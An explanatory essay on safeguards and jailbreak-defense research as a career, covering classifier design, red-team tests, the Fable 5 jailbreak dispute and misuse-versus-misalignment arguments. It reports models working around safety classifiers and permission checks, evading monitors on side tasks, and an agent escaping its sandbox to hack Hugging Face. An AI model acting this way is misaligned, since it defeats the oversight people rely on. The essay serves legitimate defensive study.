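# Jailbreak defense and safeguards research as a career in AI safety

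## What is safeguards research, and why do its leaders call it a safety career?

Safeguards research is the work of developing and testing defenses that stop people from using AI models to cause serious harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. They also run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that judge whether a request or an answer is harmful and can block it. In addition, they monitor traffic for signs of abuse and ban accounts. Safeguards researchers design these measures, attack them to find weak points (called red teaming), and then fix them. The explicit case for doing this as a career in AI safety comes mostly from people at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

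Jailbreak defense is the best-known part of the field. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks hardly matter. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks*, Anthropic researcher Mrinank Sharma gave the example of one that makes a model swear. A universal jailbreak is more serious because it works across a wide range of harmful requests, so a person who has found or copied one doesn't need a new trick for each question. An early example, "Do Anything Now", told the model to play a character free of all rules.

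The difference matters because building a weapon takes many steps. With a universal jailbreak, a novice can keep getting answers instead of getting stuck after the first. In a 2025 report on its defenses, Anthropic was therefore most concerned about jailbreaks that extract detailed and accurate information on most of the questions in a dangerous field.

### Misuse and misalignment

Jailbreaks are part of the problem of misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm. Misalignment is a different problem, where a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend.

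Suppose a public library gives its members an AI assistant that can look up loans and cancel fines. A member who owes four dollars gets his fine cancelled by telling the assistant that he is the head librarian running a test, which is misuse. The next day a real librarian asks the assistant to reduce the number of overdue books, and it marks them all as returned. This is misalignment, because the request was legitimate but nobody wanted the result.

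A filter that screens requests might have caught the member, but it would have found nothing wrong with the librarian's message. Only a person or system watching what the assistant did next could have noticed that problem. Much of the disagreement about this career concerns how much a defense against the dishonest member also helps with the second kind of failure.

### Why a release can depend on safeguards

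A model that can help a biologist with a stalled experiment may also be able to help someone make a pathogen, and a developer that releases a model to the public has little control over who uses it. When testing finds a dangerous capability, the developer can withhold the model, limit access to vetted users, or add defenses good enough for general release.

Anthropic has combined the last two. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one set of model weights released under two names. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the general public with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1, with looser ones, to vetted individuals and organizations. Cruder safeguards make the public version less useful. Anthropic launched an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, with almost all biology queries blocked, because it could not separate useful from dangerous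 biology precisely enough to block fewer. Every refused question from a student was a false positive, meaning a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. Better safeguards research would have let more of those questions through.

Anthropic set its own rule for these situations in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework from September 2023. The policy matched levels of capability with levels of protection, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The May 2025 version of the policy allowed some delay. If the required ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level until they were.

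Anthropic first used ASL-3 that month, with Claude Opus 4. The level is meant for models that might help people with basic technical skills make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was such a model. It applied the protections as a precaution, partly to refine them before it needed them.

One half of the standard covered security, meaning protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who has the weights can run the model without any classifiers. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. The weights are so large that this limit makes them slow to copy out.

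The other half concerned deployment, and its measures covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were meant to stop a user from getting sustained help through a whole weapons project, beyond what the user could manage without a language model. Anthropic did not set out to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent, or to defend against jailbreaks that work only in isolated cases. It also said that it expected people to find new jailbreaks, so the standard required a system that is hard to break and quick to repair rather than unbreakable.

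How the pieces fit together is clearest from a plan of October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) still keeps on its policy page. The plan had four layers:

1. Access controls decide which safeguards apply to which users, so that a vetted partner can work with fewer restrictions.
2. Classifiers read each request and each answer in real time. The one that reads answers updates its score as the model writes, so the user does not have to wait for a check at the end.
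3. Slower classifiers go over the conversations afterwards. In one version of the design, a small cheap model scans everything and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model.
4. When these checks or an outside bug hunter turn up a new jailbreak, staff patch the hole and retrain the classifiers on it.

The second-layer classifiers became Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company trains on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed.

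In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy that created the ASL-3 label with a rewritten third version. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, the company no longer uses numbered levels to define what future models will need, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid. It keeps the ASL terms for existing protections and promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections". The capability that requires them is now called "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production", meaning significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using such weapons, with the potential for catastrophic damage. That threshold omits radiological and nuclear weapons, which the 2025 measures covered. Anthropic refers to a model that reaches it as CB-1.

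### Who does the work at Anthropic

Three groups come up in the sources, and their borders are blurry.

Ethan Perez has led the oldest line of work. 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez*, a profile by an organization that gives career advice, traces his interest in AI safety to his undergraduate years, when he read its website and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. His doctorate at New York University was on fixing undesirable behavior in language models, and he joined Anthropic in 2022. According to the profile, he leads the adversarial robustness team, whose research aims to reduce the risk of catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI. Adversarial robustness is how well a system holds up when someone tries to make it fail. His work has always extended beyond jailbreaks. MATS's *Ethan Perez*, a page from a training program for AI safety researchers, also lists AI control, the study of how to limit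 the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. His earlier work includes "sleeper agents", models with hidden bad behavior that survives safety training.

The Safeguards Research Team was new in early 2025. Anthropic's February 3 post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), credits the team with the classifiers. Anthropic later introduced the team formally on its Alignment Science blog, naming nine members and Sharma, who has since resigned from the company, as leader. The classifier paper (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, in *Constitutional Classifiers*) lists Perez last, a place that by custom goes to a senior researcher. Eight of the nine members co-wrote that paper, so Anthropic had in effect turned a successful project into a permanent team.

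Both research groups belong partly to alignment research and partly to the wider Safeguards organization, which builds the deployment infrastructure, runs the safety mechanisms and maintains the rules for users. Dave Orr took charge of Safeguards in 2025, after similar work at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's 2025 job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Robustness* places the Robustness Team in Alignment Science and, a sentence later, in the safeguards organization as well. Anthropic's advertisement for Sharma's team, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Safeguards*, has almost the same wording, and both promise work on immediate safety problems and longer-term research. For an applicant, the practical difference is between these research teams and the staff who keep the deployed systems running, though even that division isn't strict, since Orr was hiring research scientists too.

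### The case for the career

Perez supplies less of the argument than his position might suggest. Both profiles describe what he studies and why, but neither advises anyone to take up jailbreak defense. In February 2025 he appeared with Sharma, Jerry Wei and Meg Tong in a 74-minute Anthropic video, which getAbstract's *Defending Against AI Jailbreaks* (2025) presents as a discussion of how the group developed the classifiers. One of the points it lists is that universal jailbreaks are especially dangerous because they let people without expertise get past safeguards repeatedly. That is a reason to want the work done, but not a sufficient reason for a particular person to choose it over something else. The explicit case comes from Sharma's team, in its introduction, and from Orr, in a hiring post.

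In *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* (2025), Dave Orr told machine learning specialists that the Safeguards team deals with harms of the present and near future. He said that more capable models, and models that act on their own over many steps, were opening a riskier period in which malicious users could do very significant harm, and he called the jobs very high impact. He also said the work is difficult. In cybersecurity, legitimate work and attacks can look almost identical, and in biology and chemistry, material taught to students can overlap with what is used to develop weapons. Judging a case well may require considering the request, the model's answer and signals from the user's account together.

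When Orr wrote, the danger was still partly hypothetical, and ASL-3 was a precaution in case Claude could give dangerous help. Anthropic's assessments have since moved closer to his view. In October 2026, it put even Claude Haiku 5.5, its small and fast model, in the CB-1 class on its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). The classification is still cautious and doesn't record actual harm, and for Haiku it rested on automated tests alone. But Anthropic now considers the capability that justified special measures for its best model in 2025 to be ordinary across its range.

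Sharma's team also expected its closeness to the deployed product to bring rapid feedback on whether its solutions work. This is plausible, and it is a real attraction for a researcher. A successful jailbreak is a visible failure, and outsiders will look for one without being asked, whereas someone who studies whether a future model might deceive its makers can wait years to learn whether a method was any good. The feedback is uneven, though, because users complain about false positives at once, while a person who has found a universal jailbreak and means to use it has every reason to keep quiet. Paid bug hunters and the slower monitoring classifiers matter so much because, without them, a lack of reports could mean either that the defense holds or that nobody has noticed it failing.

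The team also expected to gain experience in putting safety techniques into production. A classifier in a product has to be accurate, as it would in a paper, but it also has to run while a user waits, at a cost the company will accept, and stay accurate across millions of conversations that have nothing to do with weapons. By the time of Orr's post, classifiers and probes (classifiers that use little compute and read a model's internal activations instead of its text) ran on every turn of every conversation with Claude Opus. Few safety techniques are used that widely, and people who have taken one from an idea to a running system have learned things they would not need to know to publish a paper.

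The claim most likely to persuade someone who worries mainly about misalignment is that safeguards methods also apply to it. Anthropic touched on this briefly when it introduced Sharma's team, saying that the team would develop monitoring for both misuse and misalignment, and that working beside the Safeguards organization would help it spot early signs of misaligned models. Orr's post doesn't make this argument, but a commenter called the transfer of methods the main reason to do the work.

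Anthropic's later results give concrete examples of the link. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, the company found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. This is a mild form of the library assistant's second failure. Anthropic also tests whether its models can carry out a harmful side task while an automated monitor is running. On one such test, with the model's written reasoning hidden from the monitor, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time and Haiku 5.5 only 6%, partly because Haiku often declined to try. So monitors are in use against both problems, but they still miss a lot when the model is capable. These results don't show whether someone who has spent two years on weapons classifiers is the right person to improve these monitors.

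In the discussion of his post, Orr also argued that good safeguards at Anthropic can push other companies to do better. For example, he said that what Anthropic did had influenced him when he was at Google DeepMind. He added that Anthropic planned to keep publishing the research behind its safeguards.

### Which claims evidence can test

The claim of "very high impact" is hard to test as stated because it is about counterfactual impact, the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened without them. Nobody can observe the Safeguards team Anthropic would have had if a given applicant had gone elsewhere.

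The narrower claims are easier to check. If the danger is near, capability tests should show that models give novices real help with weapons, and investigators should find people seeking that help. If deployment gives useful feedback, records should show which jailbreaks were found, how long each took to find and fix, and that later versions resist more attacks while blocking fewer harmless requests. The claim about production is true only if the research was put into running systems and stayed there. If Orr is right about influence, other developers should have adopted similar defenses after Anthropic published its own. And if the methods carry over to misalignment, tools built to catch dangerous users should also catch misbehaving models, including those trying to avoid detection.

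## What has the research put into production, and how well has it held?

Constitutional Classifiers are the best test of the claims about production and feedback, because Anthropic has published results for two generations and uses their successors on its most capable public models. Their record is good on cost but less clear on robustness. In June 2026, a dispute over one reported jailbreak took a model offline for 19 days.

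### From written rules to a stopped answer

Anthropic calls the written rules behind the classifiers a "constitution". The chemical weapons version allows explaining high-school chemistry but prohibits helping someone acquire or purify restricted chemicals. Anthropic found the list of allowed topics essential for keeping false positives down.

A language model without refusal training then generates questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. Anthropic adds many harmless queries from contractors. If a new danger appears, staff can edit the rules and generate new training data without waiting for real cases.

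In the first generation, Anthropic used this data to train two language models as classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. After each token (a word or part of a word), the answer classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold.

Training the second classifier is awkward because the label, harmful or harmless, belongs to the whole answer, while the classifier has to judge from the part it has seen. Anthropic penalizes it at every token for the gap between its estimate and the final label. The estimate is a mixture:

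score at token t = (1 − ω) × p(t) + ω × the highest p so far

Here p(t) is the classifier's probability of harm at that token, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. The "highest so far" term matches deployment, where one high score ends the answer. Using it from the start would make training unstable, because the classifier would learn only from the highest-scoring token in each example.

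### The tests of 2025

The figures people quote from 2025 come from different systems. The first was a prototype that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 183 who took an active part spent more than 3,000 hours over two months and submitted 113 reports. No report got all ten questions answered, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. At full detail, the best participant got six answered across all their reports.

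Those partial successes matter less than they may seem. In a simplified model, Anthropic treated a weapons project as a chain of steps, with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. For ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the steps are no longer independent.

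The prototype was also impractical as a product because it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Anthropic therefore built an improved version with a longer list of allowed content and smaller classifiers that were cheaper to run. In a test using 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, the new version cut the success rate against Claude from 86% to 4.4%. No human attackers took part in this test. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and compute costs rose by 23.7%.

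From February 3 to 10, 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to jailbreak the defense in a public challenge with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. The defense held for the first five days. In the last two days, four participants cleared all eight levels. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic judged borderline universal.

The participants had help that a real attacker would lack. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while an attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in a real product it could have investigated suspicious users and patched holes. Still, testers had spent a similar number of hours on the prototype without breaking it. The questions and rules were different in that test, but the prototype probably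 held up partly because it refused so much.

### A cheaper second generation

Further attacks on the old design exposed a weakness in judging requests and answers separately. An answer can look harmless until it is read with the question. Anthropic replaced the two separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates each answer in the context of the conversation. This cut the rate of serious vulnerabilities by more than half but used 50% more compute, so most of the remaining work went into reducing its compute use.

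The solution was to have a probe screen everything first. For each token, the probe multiplies each of Claude's activations by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. Claude has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In Anthropic's worked example, a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate small model takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. During training, Anthropic averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger it.

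If the probe's score is high, as it is for about 5.5% of traffic, the system passes the exchange to a stronger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The two make somewhat different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone. Because a high probe score only triggers a second check, the probe can flag exchanges on weaker evidence.

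The table gives Anthropic's comparison of the designs it tried. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Compute, relative to the old design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, retested | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
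| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest success. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, which is little enough to use it on all traffic.

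The new system reduces false positives by less than the 87% Anthropic reports. In the table's fairer comparison, the old design refused 0.073% of traffic when Anthropic retested it, or 730 requests per million, and the new one refused 0.05%, or 500. The two intermediate designs refused fewer still. Anthropic's 87% instead compares the new 0.05% with the 2025 figure of 0.38 points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million harmless requests. But the 2025 figure is a rise over the refusals Claude already made, in a small sample, while the new one is the share of traffic the system flagged in December 2025, during a month-long trial in which it scored real conversations without blocking them.

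Robustness probably improved too, though one vulnerability is limited evidence. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If each attempt were independent, the chance of finding one or none at that rate would be about 12%.

The final system may still have a universal jailbreak, even though attackers found none in 1,700 hours. Participants in Anthropic's bounty program had also failed to find one in the two-stage design without a probe. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that expert attackers outside the program then found several, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

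A successful attacker may also end up with a worse model. Two attacks that got past the old design cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. Because the two results differ so much, Anthropic worries that someone could find an attack that does less damage to the model.

### How far to trust the tests

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Javier Rando and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is harder to tell whether a defense works for language models than for image classifiers, because it is harder even to define what the attacker may do and what counts as success. For a decade, researchers had mostly studied tiny changes to images that make a classifier mislabel them. Although that problem is precisely defined, progress was slow, and later attacks broke many published defenses.

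Anthropic concluded that the most successful participants in the prototype's bounty program had mainly exploited the grading rather than beaten the classifiers. Another report looked like a universal jailbreak until staff traced it to a programming error, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had triggered. A test can therefore make a defense look weaker or stronger than it is, and attacking the classifier alone would have missed the programming error, which mattered to users.

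The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has attacked the safeguards of several developers, is probably the most important outside tester. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but finding them had become much slower. For biological misuse, it took its experts about 10 minutes to find one on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

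Anthropic's own data show much the same. In its retest, four universal jailbreaks of the old design took 27 hours each on average, and the only one found against the exchange classifier took 100. The extra time helps if the developer is monitoring use, because a person who spends days probing a system leaves a trail of blocked requests, but it helps less once somebody publishes the jailbreak and others can copy it.

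### Fable 5 and the export controls

Claude Fable 5 was a much harder test, because its safeguards had to cover cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often ask the same questions. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in the month before launch the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. It also set a wide "safety margin" by designing the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless.

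Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026. Blocked requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead of being refused, which Anthropic said happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That could mean up to 50,000 sessions in a million, far more than the 500 refusals above, but a session can contain many requests and these classifiers covered more subjects. Before launch, more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing produced no universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first round of testing.

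Within days, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model, which Anthropic denied, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had more effect. They had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told administration officials about its findings on Thursday, June 11, and that at least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government then gave the company 90 minutes to do so, citing a national security threat without giving details. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter placing Fable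 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users that night.

CyberScoop reported that the government worried that if US researchers could get around the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the vulnerability or paused access.

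Anthropic replied that the finding gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic said the Amazon researchers had only gained access to routine defensive work, which the classifiers block to provide a safety margin.

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response did not fit the report's contents. She said the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask, which all AI models need to be able to help with. Fortune (2026) reported that she considered the technique easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. Techzine reported that she denied a jailbreak had occurred, and that more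 than a hundred security experts called on the government to lift the ban.

Her denial is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description. If a prompt got past classifiers that were meant to block the behavior, it was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if it unlocked nothing dangerous. On the more important question of harm, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is strong evidence, although the company had a commercial interest in the answer. Moussouris said she was the only outside expert who had read the report, and Anthropic had chosen her. The dispute fits Rando and colleagues' argument, because the two sides had no agreed way to decide whether the defense had failed.

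Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and trained another classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, Anthropic said, considered both versions extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for American companies and federal agencies, more than 100 of them according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

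The new classifier also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often, though Anthropic didn't say how much more. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is right, ordinary programmers were interrupted more often to block something that a much smaller model could already do.

To avoid a repeat, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal in Anthropic's post has four criteria:

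1. Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already available.
2. Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works for.
3. Ease of weaponization: how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack.
4. Discoverability: how easily someone else could get hold of it.

Going by Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low for capability gain but high for ease of weaponization, since it was simple to use. Officials and Anthropic may therefore have been arguing about different things. Officials saw how easily researchers had bypassed the safeguards, while Anthropic looked at what the researchers had obtained. A common scale would at least make such a disagreement explicit. But the companies drafting it would be grading failures in their own products, so government testers would need to be able to check the scores.

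### The safeguards since July

In August, Anthropic reduced false positives by rewriting the constitution for Fable 5's biology classifier to describe harmless uses in much more detail, then retraining the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Most of the reduction was in health and education questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained off limits, so the model was still of little use to professional biologists.

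When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity safeguards to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. This permitted most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that interruptions from these safeguards fell by about 60% per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Both the looser rule and a more accurate classifier contributed to the drop. Two outside organizations and an automated attack system tested the new safeguards, and Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. This is a different standard from "no universal jailbreak", so the result doesn't show whether Fable 5.1 is harder to break than Fable 5 was.

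Fable 5.2, released on November 9, still has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) refers users whose work these safeguards block to expanded verification programs, through which organizations can apply to use Mythos.

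## Does it reduce risk as much as work on misalignment?

A safeguard can work well and still do little for safety overall, if the worst dangers lie where it can't reach. A commenter made this objection under Orr's hiring post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, and concluded that most people able to do the job could do something even better, such as reducing the risk from misalignment. The objection has five parts:

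1. Misuse is a smaller risk than misalignment.
2. API misuse, which happens through a service the developer runs and can monitor, is much closer to a solution, or at least to a cheap one.
3. API safeguards do nothing about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or about stolen ones.
4. Most of the risk from API misuse comes from other companies' models, and Anthropic's safeguards probably won't spread to them.
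5. Misalignment research, at Anthropic or elsewhere, might well make several companies safer.

Orr replied that he fully endorsed work on alignment. He disputed only the point about spread, because he expected companies to copy each other's good safeguards. He did not argue that misuse was the larger risk.

### Is misuse the smaller risk?

Nobody has measured either risk, so people argue from what each kind of catastrophe would require. A detailed exchange on this began in December 2023, when Aidan O'Gara argued in *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* for more work on defending models against attack. He found bioterrorism the most convincing danger. He cited an MIT class in which students got past chatbots' safeguards and, within an hour, had the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and pointers to laboratory protocols. He conceded that the models of the time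 might be no more useful to a bioterrorist than a search engine.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works mainly on misaligned AI, doubted that API misuse was the best thing for many people to work on. He expected large-scale cybercrime or political manipulation to take a huge number of queries. He thought society would therefore probably notice well before the damage was comparable to ten million deaths, and that governments could then restrict access to powerful models.

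That argument is now weaker for cyberattacks. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Adam Gleave, who heads the research nonprofit FAR.AI, discusses an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had removed the model's cyber safeguards for testing. An agent that can carry out a whole intrusion alone gives society less warning than a criminal who has to ask for help thousands of times. The same ability also makes a misaligned model more dangerous, so the incident is a reason to worry more about both misuse and misalignment.

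Greenblatt doubted that AI help would make a bioterrorist attack with more than 100 million deaths much more likely, because the attacker would still need repeated laboratory work and few competent people want to kill on that scale. He acknowledged that many people who knew more than he did disagreed, partly for reasons they considered too dangerous to publish. Anthropic's recent CB-1 classifications address only part of this dispute, because they concern how much help a model can give and not how often an attacker with that help would still fail in the laboratory.

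Another participant pointed out that if catastrophes are hard to cause, people should also worry less about misaligned models. The reply was that a model acting on its own has advantages a human attacker lacks. It could earn money, recruit followers and work on a weapon for months without depending on a person to ask the right questions. If it had copied itself to hidden data centers, no developer could stop it by closing an account. This is a good reason to think the worst case is worse for misalignment, though it doesn't show how likely that case is.

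Real incidents of both misuse and misalignment have now occurred. Gleave cites two cases of misuse. Google disrupted an attacker who had used AI to develop an exploit for an unknown software flaw, and Cambridge researchers found that Boko Haram members were using language models to troubleshoot explosives and training each other in jailbreaking. As for misalignment, he treats the Hugging Face hack as reward hacking, in which a model cheats to score well on its task. So the commenter may be right that misalignment is the larger risk, but that view relies more on judgment about future models than on evidence from present ones.

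### How close is API misuse to a solution?

Greenblatt thought a company could manage API misuse even if its models were easy to jailbreak, because it can monitor its users and ban them. In his example, a bioweapons project takes 100 queries, and monitoring has only a 5% chance of catching each one. The chance that all 100 go undetected is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Human reviewers would have to read only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries.

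If 200 people tried, about one would succeed on average. Greenblatt proposed shutting down the service or tightening the monitoring once the FBI had more than three open investigations. A more serious problem is that the 100 chances are not independent if someone has a jailbreak that reliably fools the monitor. Greenblatt hoped to prevent this by combining several different monitors and banning people before they could experiment much.

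O'Gara replied that the plan still needed automated monitors that were hard to fool, because people could not read everything. He estimated that reviewing every message from a typical ChatGPT Plus subscriber, who paid $20 a month, would cost $6.25 a month at wages of $5 an hour and $18.75 at $15 an hour.

Since then, compute overhead has mostly stopped being a problem, at least at Anthropic, where the newer classifiers add about 1%. Gleave has also become more optimistic about defense. He worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and thought the problem was unsolvable for most of that time. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he now thinks defenders have the advantage when an attacker needs detailed help over many messages, because the model has to understand the harmful purpose and keep helping for thousands of tokens without triggering any monitor. He is less hopeful about cybersecurity,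 where harmful and ordinary code look alike, and he thinks a determined expert can still break the best systems in weeks.

This supports the commenter's view that API misuse is closer to a solution. Researchers are more likely to achieve something on a problem that is already seeing progress, but they may also have less risk left to remove.

They may also not be needed if companies will pay for the work anyway. Greenblatt thought AI companies had a strong reason to invest because serious misuse would threaten their commercial success, but O'Gara expected many to refuse monitoring if it was expensive. Anthropic, at least, doubled the safeguards staff working on the problem before launching Fable 5. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) describes Anthropic's recruitment of specialists in dangerous fields at salaries in the mid to upper $200,000s. If Anthropic would have filled a post anyway, the counterfactual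 impact of taking it is the difference between your work and the next candidate's.

That discount also applies to alignment jobs at AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra and confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had done poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier models, and was more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

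Misalignment findings, like safeguards findings, can keep a product off the market. A company that can't release a product for this reason has a commercial reason to hire people who can fix the problem.

### Other companies' models

In July 2026, FAR.AI published the most direct test of whether safeguards spread. Its researchers combined known jailbreak techniques into about 1,500 attacks and ran them against four leading models. They then estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on at least three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons.

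*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and puts the cost of finding one with the methods tested at more than $14,000. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could each be jailbroken for under $300. For Grok, a jailbreak that worked in every field tested cost $58, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. These are costs for a low-effort attacker. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt after each refusal, so the two stronger models passed only a minimum standard, and an expert may still be able to jailbreak them.

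If Claude refuses to help an attacker, they can try Grok next. FAR.AI therefore argues that the field's safety depends heavily on its least protected models, which supports the commenter's objection. Making Claude harder to jailbreak helps most when Claude can do something dangerous that less protected models can't. When all four models can give the same help, the extra protection mainly leads the attacker to use another model.

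The results only partly support Orr's reply. OpenAI's defenses did as well as Anthropic's, though we can't tell from the test whether OpenAI copied anything. Orr said Anthropic had influenced him at Google, yet a year later Google's model was one of the two that were easy to break. Both weaker models held up noticeably better on biology questions than on chemical, radiological, nuclear or explosives questions. Gleave thinks this is partly because every company started with biology and voluntary commitments concentrated on it. Companies seem to have come to share priorities more than methods.

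Anthropic has kept its promise to publish, and FAR.AI says every weakness it found has a publicly described defense that another developer already uses. So a lack of published research isn't holding the weaker companies back. Gleave said that when FAR.AI reports a serious universal jailbreak, one developer may treat it as an emergency while another replies that fixing it is not on its roadmap. More research at Anthropic won't change that by itself. Public rankings, government purchasing rules or regulation might, and FAR.AI proposes its minimum standard for such uses.

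Misalignment work has the same adoption problem, which the commenter doesn't address. At a FAR.AI workshop, someone proposed that developers notify each other before training a model to reason in a form that people can't read. The notice would not have revealed the method, but developers still resisted the idea for fear of leaking intellectual property. An alignment method that could be useful to every company may therefore not spread beyond the one that developed it.

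### Open-weight and stolen models

The commenter said open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. The best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, are still only months behind. FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. The developer of an open-weight model can't ban users who run it on their own computers or patch the copies they have downloaded. Gleave expects that if every American developer adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models.

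API safeguards mostly delay misuse of any particular capability until an open-weight model catches up or someone steals the original model. The commenter expected such theft to happen by default with powerful models. A delay of some months helps if people use it to fix software or improve defenses against disease, but it falls far short of a solution.

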